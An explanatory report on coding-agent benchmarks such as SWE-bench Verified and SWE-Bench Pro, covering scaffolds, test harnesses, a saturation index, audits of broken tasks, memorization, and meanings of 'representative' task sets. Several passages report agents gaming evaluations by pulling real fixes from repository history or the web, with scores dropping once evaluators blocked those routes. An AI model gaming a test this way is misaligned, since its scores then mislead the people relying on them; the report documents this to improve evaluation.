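# Benchmark saturation and representative task mixes for coding agents

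## What is a coding-agent benchmark, and how is its score produced?

A coding-agent benchmark is a fixed set of software tasks that people use to compare AI systems that write code. Each task has a prescribed check, and the score is usually the share of tasks on which a system's work passes. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use the same benchmarks to test whether a new method helps.

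Such scores have two recurring problems. The best systems may all score close to the highest result the tasks allow, so the score no longer distinguishes them, which researchers call saturation. The mix of bug fixes, new features and refactoring may also differ from the work a reader takes the score to represent. Understanding how a single task contributes a fraction of a percentage point to the score helps in judging both problems.

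### The model, the scaffold and the harness

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. Software called a *scaffold* gives it these abilities. The scaffold provides tools for reading files, editing code and running commands, carries out the commands the model writes, returns the results as text, trims the record when it grows too long, and starts the next round. A model and its scaffold together make up a *coding agent*. When a model opens a file in *SWE-agent* (2024), an early scaffold, its only information about the codebase at that moment is the text it gets back: the file's path, its length in lines, a section of code with line numbers, and the current directory.

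A published score therefore measures a model together with its scaffold. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, tested the scaffold's effect on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 completed 50.5% of the tasks with a bare command line and 54.7% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent software. Two smaller versions gained more, with GPT-5.4-mini rising from 38.3% to 50.7% and GPT-5.4-nano from 37.4% to 52.1%. Nano scored below mini with the bare command line and above it with Codex CLI, though differences of about a point on 731 tasks may well be due to chance. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports a wider range for the older model GPT-4, which scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on one set of tasks, depending on the scaffold.

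The *test harness* is a separate program that runs after the agent has finished. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, the harness prepares a container (a sealed environment with the right operating system, language version and libraries), applies the agent's change to the code, runs the tests, grades the result, and adds up the results over all tasks.

### One task, from ticket to verdict

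The task django\_\_django-11451 comes from Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. The number identifies the pull request (a proposed code change) that solved the problem in 2019.

It began with a ticket. Augustin (2019), in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, pointed out a waste in Django's standard login function. A site can offer several ways of logging in. When a visitor uses one of the others, the standard function may receive no username, and yet it went on to ask the database for a user whose name is empty. Having found nobody, it then ran the password hasher, a deliberately slow routine that scrambles passwords. (The hasher runs for unknown users on purpose, so that an outsider cannot tell from the response time whether an account exists.) Augustin had noticed the stray query while writing tests for a different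 login package, and proposed a remedy of two lines:

```
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

Django's developers closed the ticket as fixed two days after it was opened.

The benchmark's builders turn such an episode into a task by storing it as a record. In SWE-bench's published format, the record holds the text of the issue, an identifier for the state of the code just before the fix, the human fix itself, the changes to the tests that came with it, and two lists of test names. The human fix, called the *gold patch*, is the reference solution. The agent receives the issue text and the snapshot of the code but, as OpenAI explains, does not see the tests.

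From there the agent works alone. It typically searches for the login function, reads the code around it, makes an edit, perhaps runs some of its own tests, and stops. Evaluators limit how long it can work. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) allowed at most 50 turns, and CAIS allowed 100 minutes per task. Evaluators may also need to keep agents from looking up the fix. CAIS found that agents with unrestricted command-line access could find the real fix in the repository's stored history or download the repaired code from the internet, so it hid the history and blocked the GitHub addresses.

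The gold patch for the Django task consists of exactly Augustin's two lines, so the issue text already contains the answer, and the agent only has to put the lines in the right place. The task counts as solved if two sets of tests pass. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and must pass after the agent's change, to check that the problem is fixed. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass on the old code and must still pass after the change, to catch changes that fix the issue but break something else.

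Django's test file includes both a test that the old code fails and tests of behaviour that the fix must not change. The copy in Debian's *test_auth_backends.py* comes from a later version of Django. One test calls the login function with no credentials, then with only a username, then with only a password, and checks that none of these calls queries the database or runs the hasher. The old code fails this test. Another test checks that the hasher runs exactly once for a full login attempt, whether or not the user exists, and a third logs a user in by email address on a site that uses email addresses instead of usernames. The fix must not break either of these.

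Suppose an agent pastes the two lines at the top of the function. The test for missing credentials now passes. But a person who logs in by email has no "username" at that point, because the code that looks up the email under its own label comes a line later. The function returns early, so the login and the email test both fail. The gold patch avoids this by inserting the lines below the lookup.

The harness does not compare the agent's code with the gold patch. Any change will do if it applies to the code and every test on both lists passes; Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, count such a task as resolved, and everything short of that as a failure. There is no credit for a near miss. If r is 1 for a resolved task and 0 for any other, then over N tasks

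resolve rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

and with one attempt per task this is the number that appears in a model's release notes. Each task weighs the same. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the two-line login fix is worth 0.2 percentage points, and so is a change that would take an engineer a whole day. It follows that the builders' choice of tasks also sets the weights: if four in five tasks are bug fixes, bug fixing carries four fifths of the score. Sorting tasks into kinds is less obvious than it sounds, too. Many people would call the Django ticket a bug report, but Django's tracker files it under "Cleanup/optimization".

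The issue, the fix and the tests have all been public since 2019, so they may be in a model's training data. The presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in that data is called *contamination*. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes giving GPT-5.2 this task's label and a fragment of the ticket's title. The model wrote out the two-line condition word for word. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, which slightly overstates the match, because the model put the lines at the top of the function, where they would lock out people who log in by email. Still, reproducing the condition word for word from a label and part of a title would take some memory of the case or a very lucky guess.

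### From HumanEval to SWE-Bench Pro

Early benchmarks didn't need an agent. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems. In each one, the model gets the name and description of a function and writes its body, which is then checked by an average of 7.7 tests. The problems were written by hand because the paper's models had trained on much of GitHub, a code-sharing site that already contained solutions to many known exercises.

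Jimenez and colleagues moved from single functions to whole codebases, which average 438,000 lines in their set. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only those where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, about one pull request in forty. An *issue-derived benchmark* is one built this way, from past issues and the code changes that resolved them. The method takes little work to repeat and yields real problems, but it excludes any change that came without an issue or without tests.

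The average gold patch in SWE-bench edits 32.8 lines in 1.7 files. In the 2023 tests, a search program picked out files that shared words with the issue, and the model had to write its patch in one go rather than work as an agent. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, and more than half of its patches could not be applied to the code.

Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures. In 2024 OpenAI paid 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. A task was discarded if even one of them saw a serious flaw in its description or tests, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. From the remainder, OpenAI took as many of the longer tasks as it could, chose the rest at random, and released the resulting 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which had resolved 16% of the original set with the best scaffold tried,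 resolved 33.2% of the new one. SWE-bench Verified then became the standard benchmark reported in model releases, until OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three parts. Anyone can download the 731 public tasks. Scale AI holds back another 858 so that it can later check whether models have overfitted to the public ones. It also keeps 276 tasks from start-ups' codebases private and publishes only the scores on them. Deng and colleagues left out changes of ten lines or fewer, so the Django task would not have qualified. The gold patches average 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. Deng and colleagues also had people rewrite each issue and add a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of functions that the tests expect, so that agents would not fail because they lacked information. OpenAI's GPT-5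 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the start-up tasks.

### The benchmarks in use in late 2026

Issue-derived sets are now one type among several. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) found nine coding benchmarks in the reports on the newest leading models as of October 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

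| Benchmark | Tasks | Kind of task | Reported for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 | Long changes to open-source projects, which people wrote from scratch for the benchmark | GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Complex jobs on a command line, beyond coding alone | GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 |
| FrontierCode v1.1 extended | 150 | Changes that a project's own maintainers specified and would accept | GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 |
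| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 | Implementation, scientific computing, performance, visual reasoning, AI research | Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 |
| SWE-Atlas | 284 | Questions about a codebase (124), writing tests (90), refactoring (70) | GPT-6 Astra (questions only) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | Past GitHub issues in nine programming languages | Opus 5.5 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 | Past issues in JavaScript libraries, with images or video | Opus 5.5 |
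| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,865 | Past multi-file changes, with rewritten issues | Opus 5.5 |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 | Whole web applications from a written description | Gemini 4 |

The task count for SWE-bench Multimodal comes from its original release; the current SWE-bench listing gives 100 development and 500 test tasks. The list is a snapshot, and companies have since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

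Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appear in all three reports, and the three issue-derived sets appear only in Anthropic's. The coding table in OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has no SWE-bench score of any kind. It includes a set of database migration tasks that outsiders cannot inspect and a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The table does not name SWE-Atlas, but Berndt and colleagues list it with the suffix "AA", so it may have been included through that index.

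Most of the nine benchmarks still report a pass rate, but passing can now involve more than tests. As Berndt and colleagues describe it, FrontierCode also uses a language model to judge whether a change keeps to its scope and follows the project's conventions, and failing any blocking criterion reduces the task's weighted score to zero. In Vibe Code Bench, an automated browser clicks through the finished application, and a workflow counts as working if at least 90% of its steps succeed. A score of 60% can therefore mean different things on different benchmarks, even if their tasks are equally hard.

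The gap between two models can depend heavily on the benchmark. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash score nearly the same on DeepSWE, at 74.1% and 73.8%, but on Terminal-Bench they score 57.9% and 19.1%.

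## When is a benchmark saturated, and when are its tasks at fault?

The near-tie between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash on DeepSWE may mean that the two models are about equally good at that kind of work, or that 113 tasks are too few to show which is better. People tend to call a benchmark saturated when the top scores are this close, but they use the word differently. Some mean that models have reached human level, some that scores have hit a fixed maximum, and others that the best models are statistically indistinguishable.

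*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if its top models have statistically indistinguishable scores that are approaching the highest the benchmark allows in practice. If the scores are that similar but still have room to rise, the benchmark has *stagnated*. Stagnation can end, and the slides for the paper (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on which models clustered below the ceiling until a new kind of model pulled ahead. The definition leaves out human performance because reliable human scores are scarce and because models that all outperform people may still differ from each other.

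The highest score a benchmark allows in practice is usually below 100%, because some tasks have tests that reject correct work, and an honest agent can pass those only by luck. The *noise ceiling* is the score above which results reflect faulty tasks or leaked answers more than ability. Someone has to read the tasks one by one to find it, and few benchmarks have been checked this way.

### An index of crowding at the top

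Akhtar and colleagues turned their definition into a number that anyone can compute from a public leaderboard. It compares the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the gap that chance could produce.

The calculation starts with the uncertainty of a single score. A model that passes a share s of n tasks would have scored a little higher or lower on a different set of n similar tasks, and the standard error estimates the typical size of that difference:

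SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), where n_eff = n^α

The standard statistical calculation uses the actual number of tasks, which corresponds to α = 1. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5, which counts a benchmark as having only the square root of its actual number of tasks. They did this because the benchmarks they studied range from a few dozen test items to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 even tiny gaps would make the largest ones look unsaturated.

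The uncertainty of the gap between the first score s₁ and the fifth score s₅ combines the two errors:

SE_Δ = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

Dividing the gap by its uncertainty gives R, a ratio of signal to noise, and the index S follows from R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

S = exp(−R²)

If the five models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues sort the results into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high (above 0.9).

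Take an invented benchmark of 500 tasks on which the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best 90%. The gap is 4 points whatever the value of α, but almost everything else in the calculation changes:

| α | Effective number of tasks | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38.3 points | 0.10 | 0.99 | very high |
| 0.5 | 22.4 | 8.1 points | 0.49 | 0.78 | high |
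| 1 | 500 | 1.7 points | 2.34 | 0.004 | very low |

So the same five scores can make a benchmark count as highly saturated or hardly saturated at all, depending on a setting the researcher picks. There is some reason to use an effective number of tasks below 500, since tasks from the same codebase resemble each other and 500 of them probably carry less information than 500 unrelated ones. But 22 seems far too low. The formula also adds up the two models' errors as if they came from different sets of tasks. Because the models attempt the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison can usually detect smaller differences.

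Akhtar and colleagues tested how much the settings matter. When they moved α from 0.5 to 1, the benchmarks' saturation ranking changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin. Moving α to 0 gave a rank correlation of 0.88 and left 23.3% in the same bin. Using the top three models instead of the top five gave a correlation of 0.92 and left 48.3% in the same bin. They report that most benchmarks that moved went to a neighbouring bin, so the invented example is an extreme case. Still, the index seems suitable for ranking benchmarks by how close their top models' scores are, but a poor basis for declaring any one benchmark saturated.

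The study's bins understate saturation for benchmarks in the middle of the range. Under its 95% test, two scores differ only if the gap between them is at least 1.96 standard errors, and a gap of 1.96 gives an S of just 0.02. The study cites Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, as a benchmark with strong discriminative power. But the gap between its first and fifth models is only 1.23 standard errors (R = 1.23, S = 0.22), so they are also indistinguishable by that test.

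Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as the ceiling, because the true ceiling of most benchmarks is unknown. The top model is therefore always at the ceiling, and the index cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, which its makers refresh regularly to keep answers from leaking, has an index of 0.99 although its leaders score only about 79%. Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has an index of 0.92, with leaders scoring between 98.2% and 99.2%. It makes sense to say that models have run out of room only on Math-500, and readers need the raw scores to see this.

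### What sixty benchmarks showed

The study applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of them from the reports of large AI developers. They include SWE-bench, HumanEval and two versions of Terminal-Bench, but most test knowledge, reading or reasoning. Twenty-nine of the 60 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

Nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated when α = 0.5. Setting α = 1 increases the effective number of tasks, which can only lower the index, so all the benchmarks that changed bins, about 49 of the 60, must have moved towards "less saturated". The benchmarks counted as saturated also include stagnant ones such as LiveBench.

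Age and size were the properties most consistently linked to the index. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% scored at least 0.7, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years. This trend is modest and not statistically significant on its own, but age was still linked to the index when Akhtar and colleagues fitted a regression with all the properties together. They suspect that developers gradually tune their models to any fixed test, but they cannot establish the cause from their data.

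Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to have lower saturation, partly because the formula for S includes the number of tasks. For any given gap, a bigger benchmark automatically gets a lower index. The advice to use more tasks still holds, since they make small differences easier to detect.

Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Its result is weak evidence against holding tasks back, as Scale AI does with part of SWE-Bench Pro. Benchmarks with open-ended answers did no better than multiple-choice ones, and multilingual benchmarks appeared to do better largely because they were newer. Expert-built benchmarks did seem to last longer than others of similar age.

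Forty of the benchmarks had documented faults such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or leaked items, and those forty were more saturated than the rest. They were also 20 months older on average, which gave critics more time to find faults and developers more time to exploit them. Leaderboard data can't separate the effect of the faults from the effect of age. OpenAI read the tasks themselves for two coding benchmarks.

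### SWE-bench Verified: a ceiling made of faulty tests

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score, OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

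They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require details of the solution that are not in the issue. For example, one issue is a request for the diagram generator in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to read type hints. The test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails, because the tests crash before checking its code.

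In 26 more tasks, the tests cover behaviour beyond what the issue asks for. For example, a pull request to SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, fixed three faults in one function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three. The remaining seven tasks have various other problems.

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it had selected for being troublesome. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, still well above the 5–10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is now labelled "Flawed".

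Tests can also accept wrong work. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which, on average, 7.8% of the patches that passed were incorrect. OpenAI's audit would have missed most such cases, because o3 would tend to pass tasks whose tests accept wrong answers.

A little algebra shows how the two kinds of error distort a score. Let f be the share of tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, g the share whose tests accept incomplete ones, and a the agent's true success rate on the sound tasks. If the agent fails all of the first group and passes all of the second, then

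score = g + (1 − f − g) × a

A perfect agent has a = 1 and scores 1 − f. With f at 16.4%, the noise ceiling of SWE-bench Verified is about 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Under the formula, agents also differ less in score than in ability. If f and g together make up a quarter of the benchmark, two agents that are 10 points apart in ability score 7.5 points apart.

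The estimate is rough because OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model may still solve an extremely difficult task with a good guess. But the estimate is consistent with the slowdown.

### Scores above the ceiling

Models later scored above the limit implied by the 82 faulty tasks. In April 2026, readers of the technology forum Hacker News discussed OpenAI's decision to drop the benchmark under the heading *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had by then reached 93.9%, and several readers asked how a model could solve tasks that were supposed to be impossible. That score leaves about 30 failures, so even if all of them were on faulty tasks, the model had passed more than 50 of the 82.

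Memory of training data is one possible explanation. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning placed the arrival of such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django's release notes do list it in version 4.1. So the model used its training data to supply a requirement that the task had left out.

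To see how widespread such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the solution to each task and up to 15 turns to get details from the other model. A separate model then checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models it questioned reproduced details of some tasks.

The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest that a model had seen the fix. Given only a task's label, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the corrected pattern that Django uses to validate usernames, along with the line numbers of the change. This is hard to explain unless the model had seen the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word from the astronomy library Astropy. The fix consisted of deleting those lines, so a model that had read only Astropy's public source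 code from before the fix could have quoted them. OpenAI gives examples rather than a rate, so nobody can calculate from them how many points of a score are due to memory.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) gave models only the text of an issue and asked which file contained the bug. The best models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but at most 53% of the time on tasks from repositories outside SWE-bench. The gap suggests that the models already knew the SWE-bench repositories, though they may not have memorized the fixes for particular issues. An engineer who has worked on Django for years could also guess which file contains a login bug. Knowing the codebase and knowing the fix both make the score a poor guide to how well a model works on code it has never seen.

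### Saturated or not?

Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, said in the Hacker News discussion that SWE-bench Verified was "now saturated at 93.9%" and that anyone below that score still had room to improve. AIMS, a Stanford University lab that collects AI test results, appears to disagree, as its *SWE-bench Verified* entry lists the saturation status as "No".

The two probably have different sets of systems in mind. The AIMS entry covers 134 systems, and AIMS counts each combination of model and scaffold separately in its material on agent benchmarks. Many must be well behind the leaders, since 458 of the systems with a known release date in AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank* came out in 2024 or 2025 and 68 in 2026. In such a mixed group, 500 tasks still separate strong systems from weak ones. The lab also lists the general-knowledge test MMLU as not saturated, and the results in AIMS's *MMLU*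 entry come from 150 models on a leaderboard that has since closed to new entries. The newest models probably score close together on that test.

Neither verdict quite matches the definition of Akhtar and colleagues, which depends on the spread among the top models at a given moment, so one very high score isn't enough to establish saturation. Another participant in the discussion noted that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, or 6.3 points below Mythos. On 500 tasks, with α = 1, that gap is about three and a half standard errors, so the benchmark could still distinguish the two models. No index computed from a leaderboard can show whether the gap came from skill, memory or luck in guessing function names.

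### SWE-Bench Pro: 80% on a benchmark that is 30% broken

Within months of recommending SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers its 731 public tasks. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' failed attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed these in two separate ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task in its original codebase and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task, forming their own view before seeing the filter's analysis.

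The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks this closer reading, so both counts may be too low.

Many of the faults resemble those found in the earlier audit. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specify a single space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Other tasks leave out requirements that the tests enforce, or have tests that check so little that an incomplete solution passes.

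Yet the best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If no agent could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agents' count of broken tasks and 65.9% by the engineers' count.

Thin tests account for part of the excess, because they break a task by making it too easy. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks in this group, and the engineers chose thin tests as the main fault for 9.4%. Those tasks count toward g in the formula above, and the other broken tasks count toward f. The noise ceiling is then 76.7% using the agents' figures and 75.3% using the engineers', so the two reviews differ less on the ceiling than on the number of broken tasks.

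A score of 80.3% is still above both. To reach it, even a model that solved every sound task and passed every task with weak tests would also need to pass some tasks whose instructions were incomplete, misleading or inconsistent with the tests. It would need 26 of these by the agents' figures, or 36 by the engineers'. It could pass some by guessing sensibly, for instance by naming a function the way the surrounding code names similar ones. For others, it may have remembered the original change or found it.

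Memorization seems to affect SWE-Bench Pro less than SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI ran its questioning procedure on SWE-Bench Pro in February, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could recite a complete solution. *AgentSeal*, an outside audit of all 731 tasks, searched public sources for their solutions and reported signs of direct content overlap for 12. It also found some other solutions copied into other public repositories, but warns that availability alone does not prove a model has trained on them.

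A bigger worry is that models can find the answer during the test, which CAIS guarded against in its own runs. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* and *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) both report that scores dropped once evaluators blocked routes such as the repository's later history and the web. One highly ranked model's score fell by more than 20 points. Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, reached a similar conclusion about SWE-Bench Pro in an audit that VentureBeat covered in *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve sells a rival to the benchmark it criticised, and OpenAI competes with the companies whose scores it called into doubt. But several groups with different interests reached similar findings.

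In mid-June, before OpenAI's audit appeared, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models had copied fixes from project histories. According to The Decoder, the switch raised the score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76, moving it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The switch changed the kind of task as well as the opportunity to copy, so copying may explain only part of the difference in scores. Version 2.1 of the index uses neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-Bench Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

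Faulty tasks can be repaired, but it takes considerable work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a cleaned set of 642 tasks and a separate group of 51 hard ones. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the faults that AI agents had flagged. To check that the instructions for each repaired task were sufficient, someone who had not seen the solution implemented the task again from those instructions. The builders also tightened the grading to make it harder for agents to pass without solving the task.

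### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues see saturation as a sign of success if the tasks are sound and the ability they test is clearly defined, because the best models now have that ability. If every leading agent scored 98% on a benchmark of small, well-specified bug fixes, the benchmark would be useless for ranking those agents, but a company with a backlog of such bugs would learn a lot from the result. The software company Tessl's blog quotes Yu Su, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, who sees benchmark turnover as a reflection of progress in the field.

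Akhtar and Reuel call saturation on a benchmark with known faults the worst case, because people may conclude that a question about ability is settled when the benchmark never properly measured that ability. SWE-bench Verified, at 93.9%, is close to this case. Agents have clearly improved enormously since 2023, and a rise from 40% to 90% is unlikely to come only from memorization and luck, but the last ten points are much harder to interpret.

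A benchmark's usefulness also depends on which models a team is comparing. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* argues that a benchmark near saturation for frontier models remains useful, and in its experiments with open-weight models, the choice of scaffold changed cost more than accuracy. A test that the five best models all pass may still clearly distinguish two cheap ones, and if those two are equally accurate, the team can choose on price. Benchmark builders can separate the top models' scores again by replacing easy tasks with harder ones, but this also changes what kind of work the score describes.

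## What can "representative" mean for a set of coding tasks?

Calling a benchmark's tasks representative can mean that they came from real repositories, that they include several kinds of work, or that an agent scoring 60% would complete about 60% of the work in an ordinary software team. Each claim needs different evidence, and a reader may assume the third when the builders meant only one of the first two.

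### Five uses of one word

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller studied how people used the phrase "representative sample" in everyday writing, in science and in statistics itself. Their four papers appeared in 1979 and 1980. As Fienberg, Stigler and Tanur (2007), in *The William Kruskal Legacy*, recount, the papers trace how modern random sampling grew out of a loose idea of representativeness. Baltes and Ralph (2020), in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, list five of the uses that Kruskal and Mosteller found. A "representative" sample may be:

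- one the writer approves of, with no argument given
- one that nobody's preferences or habits have skewed
- a miniature of the population, with the same proportions
- a set of typical or ideal cases
- a mixture that includes every subgroup, in whatever proportions

Baltes and Ralph consider a sample representative to the extent that it resembles the target population in the respects the researcher cares about. For a benchmark, the *target population* is the body of work to which the score is meant to apply. A benchmark can therefore be representative only of particular work and in particular respects. For example, a set of tasks could match a company's work in programming language but differ greatly in the size of the changes.

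Random selection doesn't guarantee that a sample matches the population either. In an example from Baltes and Ralph, 70% of 10,000 projects are open source, but a random draw of ten contains only four open-source projects. A draw of ten would contain four or fewer about once in twenty tries. Another researcher in the example picks 14 open-source and six closed projects by hand, which matches the population's split exactly.

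Statisticians have disagreed for over a century about whether to judge a sample by how it was drawn or by what it contains. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, traces both ideas to the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær, who wanted samples both to come from a rational procedure and to be miniatures of the population. A 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman made random selection the standard. Zhao argues for judging samples by their composition again, because social scientists can rarely draw a truly random sample. Benchmark builders have the same difficulty because, as Baltes and Ralph point out, there is no complete list of the world's software projects or code faults to draw from.

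Baltes and Ralph reviewed 120 papers published between 2014 and 2019 in two leading software engineering conferences and two leading journals, and found 204 steps in which researchers selected items to study. In 149 of these steps (73%), the researchers chose items by some criterion of their own, such as a project's popularity. Only 17 steps used random selection, and 11 of those drew from a list that was not itself a random sample. The most common justification for a sample, given in 29 papers, was that its contents were "real". That does not make a sample representative. Every bug report in Django's tracker is real, but a benchmark made only of those would provide little evidence about other kinds of work.

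### Matching, covering and picking typical cases

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, reduce the various uses of "representative" to three measurable ones. A sample can reflect the population's proportions, cover its variety, or consist of typical members of its groups. Benchmark designers may want all three, but each leads to a different set of tasks.

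**Matching** means giving each category the same share in the benchmark as in the target population. A common measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance,

TV = ½ × Σ |b_c − w_c|

where b_c is category c's share of the benchmark and w_c its share of the target population. A distance of 0.02 means that 2% of the tasks would have to change category to produce a perfect match.

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark this way from recorded requests to coding agents. A language model labelled 14,603 coding requests by task type, technical field, setting and the user's role, with finer subdivisions for two of these. A program then selected 300 requests with nearly the same share of each label, at distances of 0.006 to 0.023 from the full set. Shi and colleagues cut these to 129 by removing trivial edits, simple lookups and requests whose files they could not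 reconstruct. They tried to preserve the shares, but the published distances describe the 300 requests before this cut. The final tasks are also probably harder than everyday requests, and the selection did not match for difficulty.

**Covering** means including every category, even if this overrepresents small ones. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tests 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 100 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, chosen partly to spread them across repositories. Django's share of the tasks falls from 46% to 33%, while the subset keeps both tasks from the plotting library seaborn and the only task from the web framework Flask. Failures on unusual codebases are more likely to show up in this subset, but its plain average is not an estimate of the score on all 500 tasks. The subset covers every repository but not every level of difficulty, because it omits all three tasks that reviewers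 expected to take more than four hours.

**Picking typical cases** means choosing tasks from the middle of each group. This suits a demonstration, or an interview with engineers about how they would use an agent. It is a poor way to estimate a success rate because it leaves out the extremes. Reviewers expected 455 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified to take an hour or less, so a handful of typical tasks would probably include no long ones.

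Coverage seems to be the most popular aim in machine learning. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard examined 108 papers that introduced datasets at a major conference in 2021, counting a paper more than once if it used several ideas of representativeness. Sixty-six used coverage, 15 used matching proportions and 14 used typical cases, while ten simply asserted that their data were representative. But readers who use a resolve rate to predict results on their own work need matched proportions, which a builder who aimed for variety has not tried to provide.

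### A measure of coverage

Nagappan, Zimmermann and Bird (2013), in *Diversity in Software Engineering Research*, give the example of a population with 400 items of type X and 100 of type Y. A sample that matches the proportions has four Xs for every Y, while a perfectly diverse sample has equal numbers. They propose measuring *sample coverage*, the share of the population that resembles at least one item in the sample.

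To use it, a researcher has to specify the population, the properties that matter, and a rule for when two items count as similar. By default, categories such as programming language must be identical, and numbers such as lines of code must be within a factor of about three of each other. Two projects are similar only if they are similar in every chosen property. For a sample P from a population U,

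coverage = (number of items in U similar to at least one item in P) / (number of items in U)

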